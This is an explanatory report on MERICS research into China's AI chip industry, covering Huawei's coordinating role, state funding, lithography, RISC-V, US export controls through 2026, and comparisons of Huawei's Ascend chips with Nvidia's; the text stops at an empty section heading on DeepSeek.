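# MERICS research on Chinese AI chips and US export controls, 2023 to 2025

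## What did MERICS study, and what do the US chip controls restrict?

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a Berlin think tank that researches contemporary China. Between 2023 and 2025, three of its analysts, Antonia Hmaidi, Wendy Chang and Rebecca Arcesati, published briefs, reports and short comments on China's attempt to make its own AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. US export controls require companies to get a licence, which they often cannot get, to send listed chips, chip-making machines or design software to China. The controls aim to limit China's AI compute, the total processing power available for training and running AI models, which depends on the number and quality of chips.

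Two of the texts matter most. Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, described how Huawei, originally a telecommunications equipment maker, came to lead the country's chip effort. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, covered everything from chips to large language models. They found that China can produce its own AI chips, that these do not match those of the US market leader Nvidia, and that manufacturing holds China back more than design does.

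### MERICS and its chip research

Hmaidi first presented the Huawei work at a conference in Berlin on September 5–6, 2023. It came out in April 2024 in a series that MERICS ran with the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. On September 26, 2024, MERICS launched the China Tech Observatory, a three-year project on six fields of technology, with about EUR 460,000 from the German research ministry (MERICS, 2024). Hmaidi leads the project and works on semiconductors, Chang is a computer scientist who covers AI and chips, and Arcesati covers AI regulation. Their joint July 2025 report is a product of the observatory.

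The main pieces on chips and compute in the MERICS publication list are these, with one forerunner from 2022:

- October 2022: Arcesati and Hmaidi comment on the choices facing industry and US allies as the technology conflict escalates.
- August 2023: Hmaidi and Jacob Gunter see an uphill climb for China and unpopular choices for the West.
- February 2024: Hmaidi and Chang discuss the long-term side effects of technology "choke-points" for China and the US.
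- March 2024: Hmaidi traces China's long struggle to become integral to semiconductor supply chains.
- April 2024: Hmaidi's brief on Huawei appears.
- May 2024: MERICS posts Arcesati's brief *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024), on China's computing infrastructure, its foundation models and its ties to innovation systems outside the US.
- May 2024: Hmaidi argues that gradual US restrictions help China to work around the problems they create.
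- December 2024: Chang takes a breach of the export controls as a sign that China still struggles to produce high-end chips.
- February 2025: Chang and Hmaidi assess new US moves against Chinese AI and the fallout for other countries.
- March 2025: Hmaidi reports that Nvidia still dominates the Chinese market despite Huawei's progress.
- July 2025: Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi publish the report on self-reliance in AI.
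- December 2025: Chang calls domestic substitution in AI chips a "big gamble".

Nearly all of the evidence in the two central texts is published material. Hmaidi's endnotes cite Chinese government notices, the Chinese trade press (including its reports on Huawei's patents), and investigations by Bloomberg and Reuters. For technical comparisons, the 2025 report uses work by outside specialists such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the research firm SemiAnalysis. These sources are good evidence of who invests in whom and what the Chinese government wants, but much weaker evidence of how many chips a factory produces, because Chinese companies have reason to keep quiet. Hmaidi notes that a company that publicizes a breakthrough invites further US restrictions.

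Some of the numbers may be unreliable. Chang and colleagues write that Huawei has access to up to 70 percent of the capacity of SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, but their endnote cites Hmaidi's 2024 brief, which doesn't contain that figure. The observatory's online dashboard, MERICS's *Semiconductors*, has clearer errors, such as listing the third phase of China's main state chip fund at CNY 3.4 trillion, ten times the CNY 340 billion in the July 2025 report.

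The intended readers are European policymakers. The 2025 report ends with policy options for Europe and is meant to help officials predict US controls that might affect European companies. Arcesati and Hmaidi also wrote the technology controls chapter of *Staying focused* (2025), which Bartsch, Fix and colleagues at MERICS prepared for the Munich Security Conference.

### How companies make an AI chip

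Engineers design AI chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Western suppliers dominate the market for this software, namely Synopsys and Cadence in the US and Siemens EDA, a German-owned business with American roots. Designers also need an instruction set architecture, which specifies the commands a processor understands. Intel owns x86, the usual architecture in desktops and laptops. Arm, a Japanese-owned British company, licenses the one most common in phones, and it has to follow US export rules because its designs contain US intellectual property. China's government has backed RISC-V, an open alternative that anyone may use without a licence fee. Designing chips takes far less capital than manufacturing them, and several Chinese companies design them well, including Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Kunlun. But Chang and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, these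 companies still depended on Arm and on Western EDA software.

Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan is the world's leading foundry, and SMIC is the leading one in China. The industry labels each manufacturing generation in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean newer generations with more transistors per area. In July 2025 SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make advanced 7 nm chips. The newest chips were already at 3 nm more than a year earlier, when Hmaidi wrote her brief.

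The hardest step at the foundry is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with ultraviolet light. Three companies supplied the machines at the time of the brief: ASML in the Netherlands, and Canon and Nikon in Japan. Only ASML can build machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns, and it has never been able to sell them to China. SMIC makes 7 nm chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and a technique called multi-patterning. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares the technique to building up a detailed image from several less detailed stencils. TSMC made its early 7 nm chips this way, but every extra exposure adds time and another chance of error. China's own lithography supplier, SMEE, had machines for 90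 nm chips when Hmaidi wrote, roughly equal to foreign technology from twenty years earlier. Foundries also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and the leading suppliers of these include US firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

The processor made by the foundry needs memory that can keep up with it, because even a fast processor is idle while it waits for data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. CSIS puts traditional memory at 25 gigabytes per second and modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times as fast. Joining processors and HBM into one working chip requires advanced packaging. China has plenty of ordinary packaging capacity, which its companies must now adapt.

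High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the more serious dependency for Chinese chip designers. In 2023, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung held 53 percent and 38 percent of the market, respectively, and Micron of the US held the other 9 percent. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. When Chang and colleagues finished their research in June 2025, Chinese designers could not yet buy HBM from domestic suppliers.

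Last, data centre operators link the chips into clusters, because training a large model takes thousands of them at once. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links leave fast processors idle. Nvidia's chips are easier to connect than any other company's, and most developers have written their models for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Developers who switch to Huawei's chips also have to switch to its platform, CANN. At this stage, China depends on a foreign company's software and on Chinese programmers' habits, and building a new factory would not change that.

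### What the US controls restrict

The US government began with Huawei, which it put on the Entity List in 2019, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that may receive US technology only under licence. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, this effectively cut Huawei off from key US semiconductors. TSMC could still manufacture chips that Huawei designed. In 2020 the government applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with US technology. TSMC relied heavily on US machines, so it had to stop. The chip-policy researcher Jan-Peter Kleinhans told MERICS at the time that Huawei was also losing the design software it needed for modern processors. The government also added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020.

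The rules of October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They covered advanced AI chips, EDA software, the machines for making advanced chips, and the components a Chinese firm would need to build such machines itself. The chip ban applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on its two leading chips and sold them in China as the A800 (400 gigabytes per second) and the H800 (300), which kept considerable capabilities.

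In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test, extended the controls to chips scoring as low as 1,600, and added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the silicon. These changes brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to avoid the new limits, she would control it "the very next day". The update also applied the restrictions to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese firms from buying through third parties. By then the Netherlands had also agreed to restrict ASML's most advanced DUV machines.

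On December 2, 2024, the Biden administration extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The new rules barred sales to China of HBM with a bandwidth above 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. According to CSIS, China could still buy HBM2, which dates from 2016, under tight conditions on its use, but no newer type. The same package added 140 entities to the Entity List and restricted more kinds of chipmaking machinery, with the stated aim of making multi-patterning harder.

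It also greatly expanded the Foreign Direct Product Rule. US equipment makers had been moving production abroad and shipping to China from there. Now any listed chip-making machine could fall under US control if it contained even one chip made with US equipment, which in 2024 meant practically every such machine in the world. Exporters in countries with equivalent controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt, but those in South Korea and Taiwan were not. CSIS did not expect Chinese firms to comply inside China. The rule works through US and allied suppliers, who risk heavy penalties, but industry sources told CSIS that SMIC and Huawei had kept buying US equipment through shell companies.

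The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the rules on finished chips. In early 2025, the H20 was the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell in China. The government began requiring a licence for it in April, with a presumption of refusal, but changed course in July, when Nvidia announced that it had been assured it would receive the licences. Chang and colleagues finished their research in June, so their account still describes the H20 as blocked. Between April and July, the administration also repealed the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era framework that would have sorted countries into tiers and capped chip exports to many of them. The rule was partly meant to stop restricted chips from reaching China through countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

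A larger concession followed in January 2026, when, according to MERICS, the US approved exports of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, to China under strict conditions. Sales still needed official approval late in the year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up those approvals. The H20 and H200 decisions concern finished chips, so they don't give Chinese foundries new machines or Chinese chip designers HBM for their own products.

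The latest change, a rule the Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026, tightens the controls on data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Chang and colleagues had named such remote access as one of three ways Chinese developers got hold of restricted chips, alongside stockpiles and smuggling. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that US suppliers need a licence under the new rule to ship advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant volumes" of capacity to firms from countries under a US arms embargo. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, adds that shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil would also need licences. These requirements restore part of what the diffusion rule was meant to do. Press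 accounts disagree on when the rule starts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says it is in force from November 19, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it starts after 90 days, which would be mid-February 2027.

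## How have China's government and companies responded to the controls?

China's government has put large sums into chips and picked lead companies, above all Huawei, to organise the work. In her April 2024 brief, Hmaidi calls this a national team, a group of companies that work under one lead firm to make a technology domestically. Officials hope such teams will give China a "complete industrial chain", with every step from design to packaging done at home. China started from a low base, with domestic factories supplying 16 percent of the chips it used in 2020, against a government target of 40 percent.

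### Huawei as team leader

After losing TSMC as its manufacturer, Huawei needed a Chinese supply chain earlier and more urgently than any other large company. Hmaidi argues that this need, together with government money, turned Huawei from a telecommunications firm into the coordinator of China's whole chip industry. She compares Huawei to Samsung, the South Korean conglomerate, which can cover losses in one business with profits from another. She thinks advanced chipmaking requires this ability to absorb losses, but that it isn't enough on its own to produce good chips.

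The evidence that Beijing appointed Huawei as team leader comes mostly from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's *China Secretly Transforms Huawei Into Most Powerful Chip War Weapon* (2023), on which Hmaidi relies, cites people who say that the order came from the top of government. Huawei denied receiving government support to develop chip technology and called the report "speculation and conjecture". The evidence that Huawei acts as a team leader is stronger. For example, Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes a team of Huawei engineers who went to Jiangyin to turn SJ Semiconductor, a little-known supplier, into a competitive chip-packaging company.

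### State money and factories under other names

The central government's main instrument is the China Integrated Circuit Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. Chang and colleagues put its three phases at 139 billion yuan (from 2014), 204 billion (from 2019) and 340 billion (from 2024). Fortune (2024) gives a slightly higher figure of 344 billion yuan for the third phase, which is consistent with the MERICS dashboard's total of more than 686 billion. That phase is worth $47.5 billion, close to the $53 billion in incentives under the US CHIPS Act.

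The second phase was supposed to concentrate on the steps where China was weakest, but both early phases spent heavily on chip factories. SMIC and the memory maker YMTC came out of the programme as China's leading manufacturers, while Tsinghua Unigroup, another prominent chipmaker, collapsed. According to TrendForce, the third phase's managers have moved away from factories for older kinds of chips and towards equipment, materials, advanced packaging and AI chips, which are much closer to the bottlenecks that the US controls target.

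Huawei's share of the state's money is harder to establish. Hmaidi reports that the central and Shenzhen governments have given the company 215 billion yuan ($30 billion) since 2021 to build chip factories or help others build them. That would exceed the second phase of the Big Fund. But the figure seems to come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's lobby group. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Receiving 40 Trillion KRW in Chinese Government Support* attributes the same $30 billion to the association, citing a Bloomberg story from August 2023. The figure is best treated as an allegation about the rough scale of support.

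Huawei also invests its own money through Hubble, an investment arm it set up in 2019. Hubble bought into 28 semiconductor-related companies in 2021 alone, and its portfolio contains 97 companies, according to MERICS's *Profile* of Huawei. Hubble often invests alongside the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a fund owned by the government of Huawei's home city. TrendForce (2023) writes that the fund was created soon after the US put Huawei on the Entity List. Bloomberg found from company registration data that the fund had invested in about a dozen firms in the supply chain, including three chip factories with links to Huawei.

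Hmaidi counted five factories that Huawei was building or supporting in early 2024, none of them under its own name. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES later published a list of such companies: SiEn in Qingdao, DGGMT in Dongguan, Fujian Jinhua, and four in Shenzhen (Pensun, PXW, SwaySure and Pengjin). The Shenzhen fund owns all four, and local governments own or back most of the rest. Disclosing Huawei's involvement would bring these factories under the US licence requirement.

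### The Mate 60 Pro

Hmaidi's main example of what the team can do is the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone that Huawei launched in August 2023 with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to see how they were made, measured the processor's circuits and found them finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of 5 nm chips. It concluded that SMIC had made the chip on a 7 nm process known as N+2, without EUV lithography. Bloomberg estimated that this put China about five years behind the most advanced technology. The Biden administration had aimed to keep it at least eight years behind.

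Much of the phone's technology came from Chinese companies. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, adapted the processor from a server chip it had designed for TSMC's factories. HiSilicon also developed its own core on the Arm instruction set, a graphics unit, a 5G modem and an AI accelerator. Other Chinese companies supplied the radio module and other components, and Hmaidi notes that many of these suppliers had received money from Hubble.

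TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Huawei Mate 60 BRA-AL00 Smartphone* identified 12 gigabytes of working memory and 512 gigabytes of flash storage from SK Hynix, a South Korean company. Hmaidi writes that Huawei took the memory from a stockpile. Hmaidi also describes the phone's processor as designed and manufactured domestically, but the Chinese companies involved used foreign tools. *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) cites people who say that SMIC used equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research, some of whom add that SMIC had bought it before the October 2022 ban. SMIC also used lithography machines from ASML.

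Hmaidi could not tell whether SMIC or Huawei owned the factory that made the chip. Outsiders also did not know the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. US officials told reporters they had seen no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips "at scale", and ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, predicted that without EUV "the yield is going to kill you". Taking a phone apart cannot reveal the yield, because SMIC discards the faulty chips before they reach a phone.

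SMIC has since improved the process, but by less than a full generation in a little over two years. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the Kirin 9030, in Huawei's Mate 80 series, was made with a refined version called N+3, again without EUV. According to Particle's *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*, TechInsights found that N+3 is still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

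### Lithography and design software

SMEE has had the official task of building Chinese lithography machines since 2003. It began promising a machine for 28 nm chips in 2018, but press reports that it had succeeded were still unconfirmed in early 2024. By then Huawei was assembling its own group of suppliers. Its investment arm, Hubble, invested in a maker of lithography light sources in 2021, and Huawei registered a patent for an EUV light source in 2022. Huawei also worked closely with SiCarrier, a Shenzhen toolmaker, and Zetop, an optics company whose largest shareholder is SiCarrier. Hmaidi inferred that Huawei was becoming the coordinator of a Chinese lithography supply chain. Huawei told Bloomberg that claims of an in-depth partnership with SiCarrier were "inconsistent with the facts", but patent records showed that it had transferred about a dozen patents to the company.

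Later reporting supports Hmaidi. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to StratNews Global, which carried the findings, Huawei coordinates the companies and state research institutes involved. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) says former ASML engineers, working under fake names, built the machine with parts from older ASML equipment. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* gives 2030 as the more realistic date. A major obstacle is the mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss can make precisely enough.

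James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the prototype had still made no chips in August 2026. Two months later, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the light source is three to five years from mass production, and says its power is too low and its stability unproven.

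China is further along with the older DUV technology. In September 2025 SMIC began testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai start-up. Immersion machines print through a thin layer of water, which allows finer patterns. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese production of such machines had begun by July 2026. James puts the quantity at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. SMEE also has a new generation of machines, and DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-printing systems are Chinese. That would protect SMEE against a cut-off of parts, but a machine with Chinese components can still print too coarsely, or break down too often, for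 7 nm production.

Chip design software has received less attention. In March 2023 Huawei announced that it would work with domestic companies on electronic design automation (EDA) software for 14 nm chips. Even if the software works as promised, designers of 7 nm chips will still need Western tools.

### Why private companies joined in

Chinese governments have called for self-reliance in technology for decades, and private companies mostly ignored them. Hmaidi argues that businesses across the economy now support the goal, mainly because of what happened to Huawei. Huawei was a successful company that lost its foundry, its design software and Google's Android system because of US government decisions, and other Chinese companies could see that the same might happen to them. She cites a larger set of government incentives as a secondary reason.

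The argument is plausible, but she cannot separate the two causes, since both grew after 2019. Nvidia's failed attempt to buy Arm also made Chinese firms fear losing access to Arm's designs, as Borshoff (2022) describes in *Chips and the Open-Source Secret*. Since then, these companies seem to have been preparing for a possible loss of access to foreign technology more than giving it up. The clearest example is their work on RISC-V.

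### RISC-V

The commands in an instruction set are very basic, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programmers rarely write these commands themselves. Software called a compiler translates their programs into them, and a program compiled for Arm will not run directly on an x86 chip. So a company that chooses an instruction set also chooses the software that will run on its chips, and with x86 or Arm it depends on the owner's permission. After the US sanctions, Arm cut off Huawei. (Hmaidi dates this to 2018, but the Entity listing came in 2019.)

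Computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010, and its specification is public. A government can order Arm to stop licensing its designs, but RISC-V has no owner who could withdraw it. Hmaidi told Borshoff that restricting access to open-source technology is "very, very difficult" for any government.

The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains the standard, moved from the US to Switzerland as an extra precaution and became RISC-V International. Hmaidi puts the move in 2019 and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in March 2020. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* dates the decision to late 2019, which explains the difference. Chinese members held two of the 15 premier memberships in 2017 and 12 of 24 by 2022. These memberships cost up to $250,000 a year and can include a board seat.

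China's government has reportedly made Alibaba and Tencent responsible for developing RISC-V and for designing cores, ready-made processing units that other companies can build into their chips. In 2021 the two joined Baidu, ZTE and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in founding the Beijing Open Source Chip Research Institute. The institute published its own core, Xiangshan, which can run the Linux operating system.

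Hmaidi is cautious about these efforts. When she wrote, RISC-V was not mature enough for some uses, notably AI, and Chinese companies still used Arm whenever they could. Alibaba itself made its Yitian 710 data centre chip compatible with Arm. In Borshoff's article, she also doubted that open-source innovation would thrive under a government that wants to control information. Gitee, China's main code-sharing site, had just begun reviewing all code before publication.

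RISC-V removes one foreign dependency but leaves the harder ones in place. An instruction set does not specify how a chip's circuits carry out commands, so engineers still have to design those circuits, use EDA software to arrange and check billions of transistors, and find a foundry that can manufacture the chip. A 7 nm RISC-V chip needs the same scarce production lines at SMIC as a 7 nm Arm chip. RISC-V competes mainly with x86 and Arm in general-purpose processors. It matters less for AI chips because, as CSET explains, companies such as Nvidia typically use their own instruction sets for them.

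### The dispute over restricting RISC-V

In November 2023, members of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the Commerce Secretary that RISC-V could undermine the export controls by helping China build up its chip design industry. Serge Leef of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, thought RISC-V might save Chinese engineers twenty years of work. The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the security implications.

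In a letter, Senator Mark Warner accepted that open source benefits the US but objected to who governs the RISC-V standard (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). He wrote that Chinese firms, including Huawei and Phytium, which are both on the Entity List, hold nearly half the seats on the RISC-V board. He urged the Commerce Department to consider applying its "deemed export" powers to US firms that contribute to projects run by such companies. Under those powers, sharing technology with a foreign national can count as exporting it.

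CSET and CSIS both advise against restrictions on RISC-V. The US government has no authority over what the Swiss body behind the standard publishes, so it could clearly stop only American companies from taking part, and Chinese engineers would carry on without them. Similarly, after the 2019 controls on Huawei, US firms had to leave telecommunications standards bodies where Huawei was a member, and the Commerce Department later made an exception to let them back in. CSIS adds that members do not hand over trade secrets, because companies compete on the chips they build from the standard and keep those designs private. A ban on taking part would also hurt Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm, which all use RISC-V.

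The critics have the better argument about whether a ban would work. China already has the specification, and neither letter explains how excluding American engineers would take it away. But CSET concedes that RISC-V could matter more later. The US doesn't plan to loosen its performance limits, so ordinary processors will eventually become fast enough to need a licence, and an open instruction set would then help China make its own. Warner's worry about influence also has some basis, although CSIS describes a board divided among the US, China and Europe, with the Americans slightly ahead.

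China has continued to develop RISC-V chips. Reuters reported in March 2025 that the government planned guidance to encourage their use nationwide. A second national research institute opened in Shanghai that July, according to Li's *China accelerates RISC-V localization with new Shanghai research hub*. The start-up RiVAI has produced Lingyu, which Tom's Hardware's *China's push for chip independence continues with its first RISC-V server CPU* describes as the country's first RISC-V server processor.

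The most advanced core is probably the latest Xiangshan. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Advances Open-source Chip Ecosystem with RISC-V Breakthroughs* (2026), it is the most powerful open-source RISC-V core and scores 16.5 points per gigahertz on SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark. The score measures work per clock cycle, so the core's actual speed also depends on the clock speed its manufacturing process allows. The academy has more than 600 researchers on RISC-V hardware and 400 on software, and it released an operating system, openRuyi, to go with the core. Software may well take longer to develop than hardware. CSIS expected in 2025 that RISC-V would need at least ten years to compete with x86 and Arm in mainstream consumer electronics.

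### Secrecy and China's own export controls

Chinese companies have also responded by disclosing less, to avoid further US restrictions, which Hmaidi argues publicity can bring. Huawei barely mentioned the Mate 60 Pro at its own product showcase that September and did not advertise it as a 5G phone. SiCarrier's recruits were told not to reveal who they really worked for, according to Bloomberg. In *Keeping Value Chains at Home*, Arcesati, Chimits and Hmaidi (2024) describe a government crackdown on foreign due diligence firms and new powers under the state secrets law. They argue that officials want partly to hide China's progress from Washington.

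This secrecy makes it hard for foreign suppliers to know whether a customer is working for Huawei or the military. It also makes analysts likely to miss a hidden factory or to believe a company's boast that they can't check. Teardowns are one of the few independent checks, and in October 2025 China put TechInsights, which carries them out, on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Particle. Yet Beijing does publicise progress when doing so serves its interests. The Next Web (2026) describes a May 2026 broadcast about Huawei's chip work as a negotiating tactic aimed at the US.

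China has meanwhile built up its own export controls. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. China produces around 90 percent of the world's supply of these metals. Arcesati and colleagues found in trade data that it then stopped exporting the unprocessed metals to the US, Japan and the Netherlands, the three countries that had restricted chip equipment exports to China. Sales to other rich countries recovered to just below their old level.

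China controls exports of civilian technology through a separate catalogue, which is meant to keep industries in the country. In December 2023 the government added a ban on exporting the technology for making rare earth magnets, though as of August 2024 its controls did not limit exports of the magnets themselves. Officials considered a similar ban for solar panel technology but dropped it after Chinese companies objected that foreign competitors were already restarting production. Arcesati and colleagues see this as the general weakness of such controls, because each use encourages customers to find other suppliers and China leads by a wide enough margin in only a few technologies. China has also used its controls to bargain. In November 2025 it announced a one-year suspension of those on critical minerals, as the US cut tariffs on Chinese goods.

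## How do Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's?

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips for data centres, and CSET considers it probably the most widely used Chinese line. In mid-2025 the best Ascend chip, the 910C, had about a third of the raw computing power of Nvidia's B200. Huawei can make up for much of that gap by linking more chips together, if its customers have enough electricity. The weaknesses in its software are harder to fix, and in September 2026 leading Chinese developers still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips.

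### From the 910 to the 910C

Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC made it on a 7 nm process, and the best model had a peak speed of 320 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) with 16-bit numbers. That is slightly above the 312 teraflops of Nvidia's A100, though CSET writes that the 910 fell short of the A100 in practice. After the US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei redesigned the chip for SMIC's factories. The new version, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022, with a peak of 400 teraflops.

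An Ascend chip divides its work among AI cores. The 910 had 30 to 32 active cores, while the 910B has only 20 to 25, even though its die, the piece of silicon that holds the cores, is larger. Chang and colleagues, relying on CSET, take this as a sign of production limits. CSET offered two explanations. SMIC's process may have caused so many defects that Huawei had to switch off faulty cores on each die, or Huawei may have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips out of SMIC's scarce capacity.

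The size of the die supports the first explanation. The 910's main die measured 456 square millimetres. The 910B's measures 666, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, as quoted in a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, compared with the 120 CSET calculates for the 910. A source told CSIS that only about 16 of the 80 worked fully. Huawei may still have left out a few cores to make room for memory, since it enlarged the chip's main cache from 32 to 192 megabytes.

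CSET also attributes only 60 of the 910B's 80 extra teraflops to changes in the chip itself. A chip's peak speed is its clock speed (cycles per second) multiplied by the number of calculations it does in each cycle. According to CSET, a faster clock added 40 teraflops, and a second vector unit in each core, supporting the matrix unit that does most of the arithmetic, added 20. The other 20 came from a change in how Huawei calculates peak speed. It counted only the matrix units' work for the 910 but included the vector units' work for the 910B. By the newer method, the 910 would have reached 340 teraflops.

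Better hardware accounted for only 75 percent of the 910B's gain in theoretical peak speed over the 910. That hardware improvement was about 18 percent and took Huawei at least two years. Nvidia roughly tripled its peak speed between the A100 and the H100, released in 2022. The 910B can also hold twice as much external memory as the 910 and read it faster, an advantage that peak speed doesn't measure.

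For the 910C, Huawei put two 910B dies in one package. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 376 teraflops for the 910B and 752 for the 910C, exactly twice as much, so the whole gain came from packaging rather than a better manufacturing process. Even combining two dies seems to have been difficult. CSET found that Huawei's documents first gave the 910C 50 cores and later only 24, no more than a single 910B has, possibly because of manufacturing problems. The 910C that Huawei eventually sold did have both dies.

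These chips are also weaker evidence of SMIC's abilities than they first seemed. CSET called the 910B "a true Chinese-made alternative" to the A100. But *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained dies from TSMC. Huawei had bought the dies through another Chinese company, Sophgo, in breach of the controls. Chang and colleagues treat the story as a credible rumour and conclude that SMIC's abilities are more limited than people believed.

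Chang and colleagues rate the 910B as roughly equal to the A100 on paper, but they wrongly date the A100 to 2019. It came out in 2020, after Huawei had unveiled the original 910, so the 910B followed the A100 by about two years, not three.

### Why peak speed overstates usefulness

On paper, the 910C has 76 percent of the speed of an H100, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached only about 60 percent in tests by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. The paper figure compares peak speeds, which chips reach only when all of their units are busy.

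Slower links between chips further reduce the speed of Huawei's systems. A 910C can send 350 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its system, compared with 900 for a B200. Chang and colleagues think these connections matter more than the strength of any single chip.

Nvidia's software advantage predates the Ascend line. Its CUDA platform, released in 2007, gives developers ready-made code for the operations that AI models use, and programs written for one Nvidia chip move easily to the next. CUDA has so many users that developers can usually find an existing solution when something goes wrong. A company that switches away from Nvidia has to adapt its own code and loses access to much of this shared work.

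Huawei introduced its own platform, CANN, more than a decade after Nvidia introduced CUDA. Chang and colleagues describe frequent, random crashes that the chips do not recover from. This is a particular problem in training, where thousands of chips may work together for weeks and one failure can stop them all. Updates to CANN can also break compatibility, so a model that runs on the 910B needs significant changes to run on a later Ascend chip. A customer that moves from CUDA therefore can't expect to convert its code only once. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert their code and keep it running.

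Other Chinese chip companies have tried to avoid the problem. Moore Threads, for example, offers a compatibility layer that lets CUDA code run on its chips without changes. This makes switching much easier for customers, but Nvidia designs CUDA for its own hardware and updates it regularly, so Moore Threads has to keep adapting its layer. Chang and colleagues argue that such a layer will never be as efficient as an equally good platform built for the chip. Huawei chose to build such a platform. Customers have to do more work at the start, and the approach works only if enough of them stay to find the faults.

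### MindSpore and the Gitee count

Most developers use a machine learning framework, a toolkit for building and training models, rather than writing for CUDA or CANN directly. The leading frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are open source and come from US companies. Huawei has its own, MindSpore, which it made open source in 2020.

Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site, on April 1, 2025, to see how widely developers use Huawei's MindSpore. They found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Huawei develops MindSpore on Gitee, so the choice of site should, if anything, have favoured it.

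This count is a rough measure because it includes abandoned experiments and student exercises along with working products, and misses code that companies keep private. It also doesn't measure how many people use Ascend chips, since developers can use them without MindSpore. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and writes extensions that let PyTorch and TensorFlow run on Ascend. The count is still good evidence that Chinese developers prefer the global frameworks, and Huawei's work on those extensions suggests that it knows this.

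### DeepSeek's experience

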